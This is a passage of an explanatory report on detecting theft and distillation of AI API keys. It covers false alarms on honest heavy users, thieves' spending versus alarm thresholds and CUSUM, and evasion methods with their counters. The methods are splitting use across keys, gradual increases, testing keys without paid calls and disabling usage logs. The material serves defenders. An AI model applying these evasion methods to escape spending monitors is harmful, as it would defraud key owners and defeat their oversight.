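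### Honest customers who look like copiers

The main objection to these tests is that providers also expect heavy, regular use from their best customers. A firm that evaluates models sends thousands of similar questions, often from several accounts. In Khilar's tests, groups of three or ten accounts running a standard mathematics test triggered the main detector in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

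Total spending does not distinguish copiers from organizations that run large evaluations. Someone stole $600,000 in credits from METR, whose staff at first mistook the usage for their own evaluations. The stolen amount is more than the estimated cost of all the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure. An alarm based on total spending would flag an organization like METR before it flagged many copiers.

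Timing has the same weakness, because it can show that accounts use the same software but not what they use the answers for. Khilar included an honest company that divided one queue of jobs among ten of its own keys, and its traffic looked just like a campaign's.

Even knowing who the customer is may not be enough to tell whether its usage is an attempt to copy a model. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 蕃新聞, and US export rules allow those sales. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The same volume of requests from the same company could therefore be an ordinary sale at one provider and grounds for a ban at another.

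A provider can reduce mistakes by asking large customers what they are doing before restricting them. An evaluation firm, for example, can name its tests and list its accounts, and the provider can compare the firm's queries with that description. This is practical for a few hundred large customers but would take far too much work for every account that spends $20, so the provider has to link small accounts first and investigate the groups that spend the most.

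## How attackers keep spending below the thresholds

A thief with a stolen key can spend quickly and lose access soon, or spend slowly and perhaps keep access for months. The total loss is the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone cuts off access:

G = r × T

Here G is the total, r is the amount the thief spends each day and T is the number of days. If the rate has no effect on T, the thief gains most by spending as fast as possible. Spending slowly makes sense only if it gives the thief much more time.

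### Fast and slow theft

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the similar choice of when to use a secret way into someone else's computer system. It defines persistence as the probability that the way in will still work next time if the attacker leaves it unused, and stealth as the probability that it will still work if the attacker uses it. When persistence is low, the attacker should act at once, even for a small gain. When every use is worth about the same, as with stolen credit cards, the best policy is to start as soon as possible and continue as long as possible.

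Stolen API keys fit this description. A token is worth about the same to a thief on any day, and a key that leaks in public may not last long. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes settings that automatically disable leaked keys before thieves can use them. Other thieves may also find the key, as bots did within minutes in the Stony Brook decoy-key study. Keeping spending low doesn't help a thief if another thief's careless use gets the key revoked the next day.

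The model covers only whether to use the way in, but a key thief also decides how much to spend. Suppose the owner tests spending once, at the end of each day. If p is the daily chance that the theft sets off an alarm, and q is the daily chance that someone revokes the key for another reason, the average number of days until access ends is:

T = 1 / (p + q − pq)

The table applies this to the example key, which averages $1,000 a day with a standard deviation of $150 and has a three-sigma alarm at $1,450.

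| Stolen per day | Days, if only the alarm ends access | Total | Days, with a 1-in-7 daily chance of other revocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 261 | $13,000 | 6.8 | $340 |
| $150 | 44 | $6,600 | 6.2 | $920 |
| $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

If only the alarm can end access, a thief who takes $50 a day ends up with more than one who takes $10,000 a day, but needs almost nine months to do it. If the key is also likely to be revoked within about a week, the slow thief gets very little, while the fast thief still gets as much as before. Taking $1,000 a day is a poor choice in the first case and not much better in the second, because the alarm catches it as quickly as it catches $10,000 a day.

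Thieves also have reason to spend quickly when an account is small, because even modest theft stands out. FOTC, a cloud services company, describes a technology group that normally spent about $500 a month on Google Cloud. In May 2026, while the group's engineers were busy at an event, someone used a leaked key from an old service to run up a bill of half a million euros in three days. To stay within the normal variation of an account that spends $17 a day, the thief would have had to take a few dollars at a time. FOTC says that two months later its own monitoring stopped a second incident within hours.

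Some thefts are slow because the thief has little use for the key. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that attackers' requests to Amazon Bedrock stayed in the hundreds per day for several months, apart from two spikes in July. The larger spike brought 61,000 requests in three hours (MSSP Alert reported 80,000). About 95 percent of the prompts were for role-playing conversations, which suggests that many of the users wanted free entertainment. Low spending therefore doesn't show that a thief is avoiding an alarm, and the theft can still become very expensive within hours.

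The best victim for a thief is one like METR, whose own use was so heavy that fast spending went unnoticed for three weeks.

### How much spending can stay hidden

With a fixed daily alarm, the most that a thief can hide each day is the number of keys times the gap between the alarm and normal use:

H = n × (A − μ)

Here n is the number of stolen keys, A is the alarm threshold and μ is a key's average spending. The gap between A and μ is $450 a day for the example key, or a total of $45,000 a day for 100 such keys.

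If one company owns all 100 keys, it can reduce how much an attacker can spend undetected by also monitoring the keys' total spending. As long as spending varies independently across keys, the total has a standard deviation of $1,500, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean leaves room for only $4,500 of extra spending.

CUSUM, the running total of spending above the baseline, leaves attackers less room to spend undetected over a long period. In *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, Mashima and Cárdenas (2012) calculated that a thief could take at most the alarm threshold plus the allowance for each period without triggering the alarm. For the example key, that is $750 plus $75 a day.

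| Test | One key, 30 days | 100 keys tested separately | 100 keys, total also tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma rule | $13,500 | $1.35 million | $135,000 |
| CUSUM | $3,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |

These figures are upper limits. To reach them, a thief would have to know the threshold and see how much the owner had spent each day, and an ordinary API key usually reveals neither. A thief who took a steady $75 a day without that information would set off CUSUM after about 38 days on average, because the owner's own spending would sometimes run high.

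Attackers can sometimes discover a hidden threshold. *Dynamic Parameter Reconnaissance for Stealthy DoS Attack within Cloud Systems* describes a way to probe a cloud system for the thresholds at which it moves customers' programs between servers. Probing a spending alert is riskier for someone using a stolen API key, because they may lose the key the first time they exceed the threshold.

Mashima and Cárdenas tested electricity-theft detectors against a thief who knows everything about them. They used six months of electricity readings from 108 customers, taken every 15 minutes, and calculated the largest theft that each detector would miss. They trained each detector on the previous four weeks of readings, and each raised false alarms on about 5 percent of days without theft.

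| Detector | Share of revenue the thief could take |
|---|---|
| Forecast based on recent readings (ARMA-GLR) | 38% |
| Daily average | 43% |
| CUSUM | 62% |
| Exponentially weighted moving average | 68% |
| Comparison with similar days (local outlier factor) | 77% |

CUSUM did worse than a simple daily average, despite the calculation above, because it ran on 15-minute readings. These vary much more than daily totals, so the researchers had to set its threshold very high to avoid false alarms. A company that runs CUSUM on a key with erratic hourly spending could have the same problem.

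In one respect, the study overstates what a key thief could hide, because an electricity thief who controls the meter can replace the true readings with invented ones, while a key thief can only add to the owner's real spending. It also overstates how well the detectors would work in practice. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would mean 50 false alarms a day at a company with 1,000 keys, so the company would probably choose looser limits, which would leave more room for theft.

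### Methods of evasion and their counters

Investigators have observed attackers using some of the methods below. Researchers have tested others only in experiments, and a few are just plausible arguments.

| Method | Evidence | Counter | Cost of the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing use among many keys or accounts | Observed, though sometimes for other reasons | Totals over linked keys | Mistaken links implicate honest customers |
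| Staying within normal variation | Tested; only argued for stolen keys | Cumulative tests | False alarms when honest use grows |
| Raising use gradually | Tested | Frozen baseline | Staff must review and approve growth |
| Choosing victims with large or irregular bills | Advantage measured for electricity; only argued for AI | Separate baselines for each key and model | More labelling and more alarms |
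| Starting just after a monthly reset | Only argued | Shorter or rolling budget periods | Outages on busy days |
| Testing keys without paid requests | Observed | Unused decoy keys | Decoys miss thieves who never find them |
| Switching off usage logs | Observed | Alerts for changes to logging | Requires a separate audit log |

When attackers spread their usage across many keys and accounts, each victim sees only part of the total. Wiz describes attackers who used a proxy to manage several compromised accounts. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* reports that attackers use multiple accounts to avoid interruptions to the service they sell, but the effect on detection is the same. The accounts that Anthropic linked to distillation show the same pattern on a much larger scale.

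A company can add up the spending on its own keys, but it cannot see what the same thief is spending on other companies' keys. Only the provider can compare spending across companies, and two customers may share a network address just because they use the same office building or cloud service. If the provider automatically suspended every linked account, it could shut down an honest business that only shares an address with a suspicious one.

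Auth0, a login-software company, says thieves often use stolen keys in ways that mimic legitimate use, but gives no data. The experimental evidence comes from other kinds of abuse. In Zhang and colleagues' agent study, 18 of 69 priced attack sessions stayed below the $0.10 limit, even before the researchers designed attacks to avoid the controls. A cumulative test over many sessions could still detect the combined spending, but it would also raise more false alarms about customers whose use is growing.

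**Gradual increases.** If a baseline updates automatically, a thief can stay below the threshold by starting small and increasing slowly. Suppose the baseline is the average daily spending over the last 60 days, and a theft starts at nothing and grows by $1 a day. Daily spending stays only about $30 above the baseline, well within the example key's normal variation, but after six months the thief is taking $180 a day.

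Ficco and Rak (2015), in *Stealthy Denial of Service Strategy in Cloud Computing*, tested a related attack on cloud applications. The attack slowly intensified to cost the customer as much as possible while staying within the detector's limits on job size and arrival rate. Mashima and Cárdenas also fed undetected thefts back into their detectors' training data for up to two weeks. The thief's gains grew against every detector except the local outlier factor, which had performed worst to begin with. The forecasting detector degraded more than the daily average because it learned to treat the trend as normal.

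A frozen baseline prevents this by comparing spending with a fixed period that staff have already checked, but legitimate growth can cause false alarms. If spending on the example key grows by 5 percent a month, it averages $1,340 a day after six months, and an alarm still set at $1,450 would go off about every four days. A practical compromise is to update the baseline only after someone has identified which application caused the increase.

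Mashima and Cárdenas also looked for contaminated baselines by fitting a straight line to each customer's recent readings and checking for a steady downward trend. Almost all the manipulated records followed such a line closely or fell to zero, while honest use was less regular. A company could likewise look for an unusually steady rise in AI spending, though a successful new product might also produce one. A thief could avoid the test by increasing spending more slowly, but would gain less.

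**Large and irregular accounts.** A 3 percent increase adds $30 a day on a key that spends $1,000 a day and $3,000 a day on an account that spends $100,000. Mashima and Cárdenas estimated that about 100 of the largest electricity customers could cause the same losses as about 10,000 customers chosen at random. No published case shows a key thief choosing a victim for this reason, and METR's attacker may have been lucky.

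Separate baselines for each key reduce the thief's advantage, but someone has to label the keys and keep the labels current. Spending on research keys may remain irregular no matter how finely the company divides them. For those keys, staff could record large experiments in advance and investigate spending that doesn't match any experiment.

A monthly cap resets at the start of each month, so a thief who starts then has the whole budget available. On a key with a $36,000 monthly cap and $1,000 a day of legitimate use, a thief who spends quickly could use almost $36,000 on the first day, but only about $12,000 on the 25th. A thief who still has access after the reset can use what remains of one month's budget and then start on the next.

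A daily cap of $2,000 would limit the loss to about $1,000 on an average day, if the cap acted instantly. It would also block a legitimate month-end report that cost an extra $1,500. Some gateways offer a rolling 30-day cap, which removes the reset without restricting individual days. A fast thief could still use up whatever remains under that cap, so the company might want both.

Thieves need to know whether a key works before they use or sell it. Wiz observed a script that checked stolen credentials and their permissions for several AI services without sending any queries to a model, probably to avoid detection. Such a test costs nothing and uses no tokens, so alarms based on spending or token counts can't detect it.

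An unused decoy key, like those in hrbrmstr's experiment, can reveal a thief testing stolen keys if the owner gets an alert for every call, including calls that cost nothing or fail. Decoys are cheap, but a thief who takes one key from a running application may never see the decoys. Staff need to know which keys are decoys, or a developer may accidentally use one and trigger an alert.

Sysdig found that some attackers checked whether a victim was logging prompts and responses on Bedrock, and avoided the credentials if so. Others turned the logging off. Turning it off could also disable the faster of the two Bedrock caps described earlier, which calculates costs from the same logs. Amazon's separate audit log still records the calls and the model used, but not the details needed to calculate their cost. An alert for any change to the logging settings should produce few false alarms, because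 most companies seldom change them.

### Signals other than cost

A thief who keeps spending low can still use a key differently from its owner. A company can look for a model, region or network address that the key has never used before. These signals are most useful for finished applications, which usually run on known servers.

IP address checks work less well for developers, who travel and work from home. Applications that run on cloud servers may also change addresses automatically. The company could restrict a key to approved addresses, but then a legitimate move to a new server might cause an outage.

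The content of prompts can also reveal theft. In Sysdig's data, 80 percent of the prompts were in English and 10 percent in Korean. A company that serves only English-speaking customers would have reason to investigate a series of Korean role-playing prompts, even if they cost only a few dollars. To find them, it would have to store or inspect prompts, which may contain customers' private information.

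Requiring more than one signal before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Suppose a company runs three checks on 1,000 keys, and each check wrongly flags 1 percent of the keys every day. If any check can raise an alarm, staff receive about 30 false alarms a day. If at least two checks must agree, and their errors are independent, they receive about one every three days. But the company would then miss a thief who triggers only one check, so it may still want an immediate alert for the most serious signals, such as any use of a decoy.

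### Research on low-rate attacks

Most research on attacks that imitate normal customers concerns websites hosted in the cloud. In *Detecting fraudulent use of cloud resources*, Idziorek, Tannian and Jacobson (2011) looked for changes in which pages visitors requested. An attacker can keep the number of requests normal but may not know which pages are usually popular.

Their method used Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items account for much of the use. In its simplest form, the most popular page receives twice as many requests as the second and ten times as many as the tenth. An attacker who requests pages at random spreads requests more evenly than this, while one who repeatedly requests the same large file makes that file unusually popular.

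They also used Spearman's footrule, which measures how much a ranking has changed:

F = Σ |new rank of page i − normal rank of page i|

Suppose an attacker requests the least popular of five pages so often that it becomes the most popular. That page moves up four places and the other four each move down one, so F is 8. If the order had not changed, F would be 0.

In *Exploiting cloud utility models for profit and ruin*, Idziorek (2012) developed this work into three detection metrics and tested them against attacks designed to be hard to detect. Attackers who did not have the web log used to train the detector found it hard to imitate the normal pattern of requests. The result is less informative about attackers who have the log. For instance, an intruder who has broken into a company's AI gateway might be able to read its past requests and copy them.

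Karami, Wang and Chen (2017), in *Attribution of Economic Denial of Sustainability Attacks in Public Clouds*, point out another limit of the 2011 method. Because it examines all requests together, it can detect an attack but not identify the visitors responsible, so the owner cannot block the attacker without also blocking customers. Idziorek, Tannian and Jacobson (2012), in *Attribution of Fraudulent Resource Consumption in the Cloud*, addressed this by scoring each visitor. According to Karami and colleagues, that score depended heavily on the number of requests and would miss a visitor who made only a few expensive ones.

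Karami and colleagues built a detector for that kind of visitor. They used 32 days of records from a university department's web server, where the average visitor made about seven requests in 16 days. They scored each request from 1 to 5 by file size, then trained a model to recognize normal sequences of scores. A visitor with a very unlikely sequence set off an alarm.

The simulated attackers made about as many requests as honest visitors. When every request was for a file of at least 500 megabytes, the better of two versions of the detector caught all the attackers and wrongly flagged 0.67 percent of honest visitors. When only half the requests were for files of 50 megabytes or more, it missed about 24 percent of attackers at the same false-alarm rate. It also caught over 90 percent of attackers who chose files in the normal proportions but made 70 requests each.

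Karami and colleagues compared their detector with a simple sum of each visitor's scores, which had to flag 9.96 percent of honest visitors to catch all the attackers who requested only the largest files. The scores poorly reflected how much data visitors requested, so this result is not strong evidence against adding up costs. Three 500-megabyte files scored 15 in total, the same as 15 pages of less than 500 kilobytes each, despite containing at least 200 times as much data. An AI company knows the price of each request and can add up dollars instead, which would easily separate those visitors.

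Tracking spending per visitor fails when an attacker controls many visitors. Karami and colleagues give the example of 1,000 hijacked computers that each download 100 files of 100 megabytes a month. Each computer costs the victim about 90 cents a month, or about $900 in total. An attacker could also create 1,000 fake visitors who each have ten ordinary exchanges a month with a public chatbot. At just under six cents per exchange, they would cost its owner $592 a month. No single visitor would look unusual, so the owner would have to detect the increase in total spending or find something that links the visitors.

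The detector wrongly flagged 35 honest visitors, mostly heavy users, who made 72 requests each on average, ten times the norm. The researchers suggest exempting known heavy users, but an attacker who took over one of those accounts would then be exempt too. The method also needs past records, so it offers little protection to a new application.

Later studies have used other features. Rustogi, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning based web-traffic analysis for detection of fraudulent resource consumption attack*, grouped pages by popularity and examined the hourly requests to each group. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) detected denial-of-wallet attacks launched from small cloud programs that an attacker had taken over, but its tests covered excessive use, which is easier to notice than a slow attack.

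Mashima and Cárdenas recommend evaluating such detectors by measuring the most expensive attack they would miss. The usual evaluation uses a fixed collection of attacks, and a detector that catches all of them may still fail against someone who knows how it works. A company can apply this to its own AI spending by calculating how much a thief could spend on each key every day without triggering an alert. If a thief could add $450 a day to a busy key, the company can decide whether a loss of $13,500 a month justifies a stricter detector.
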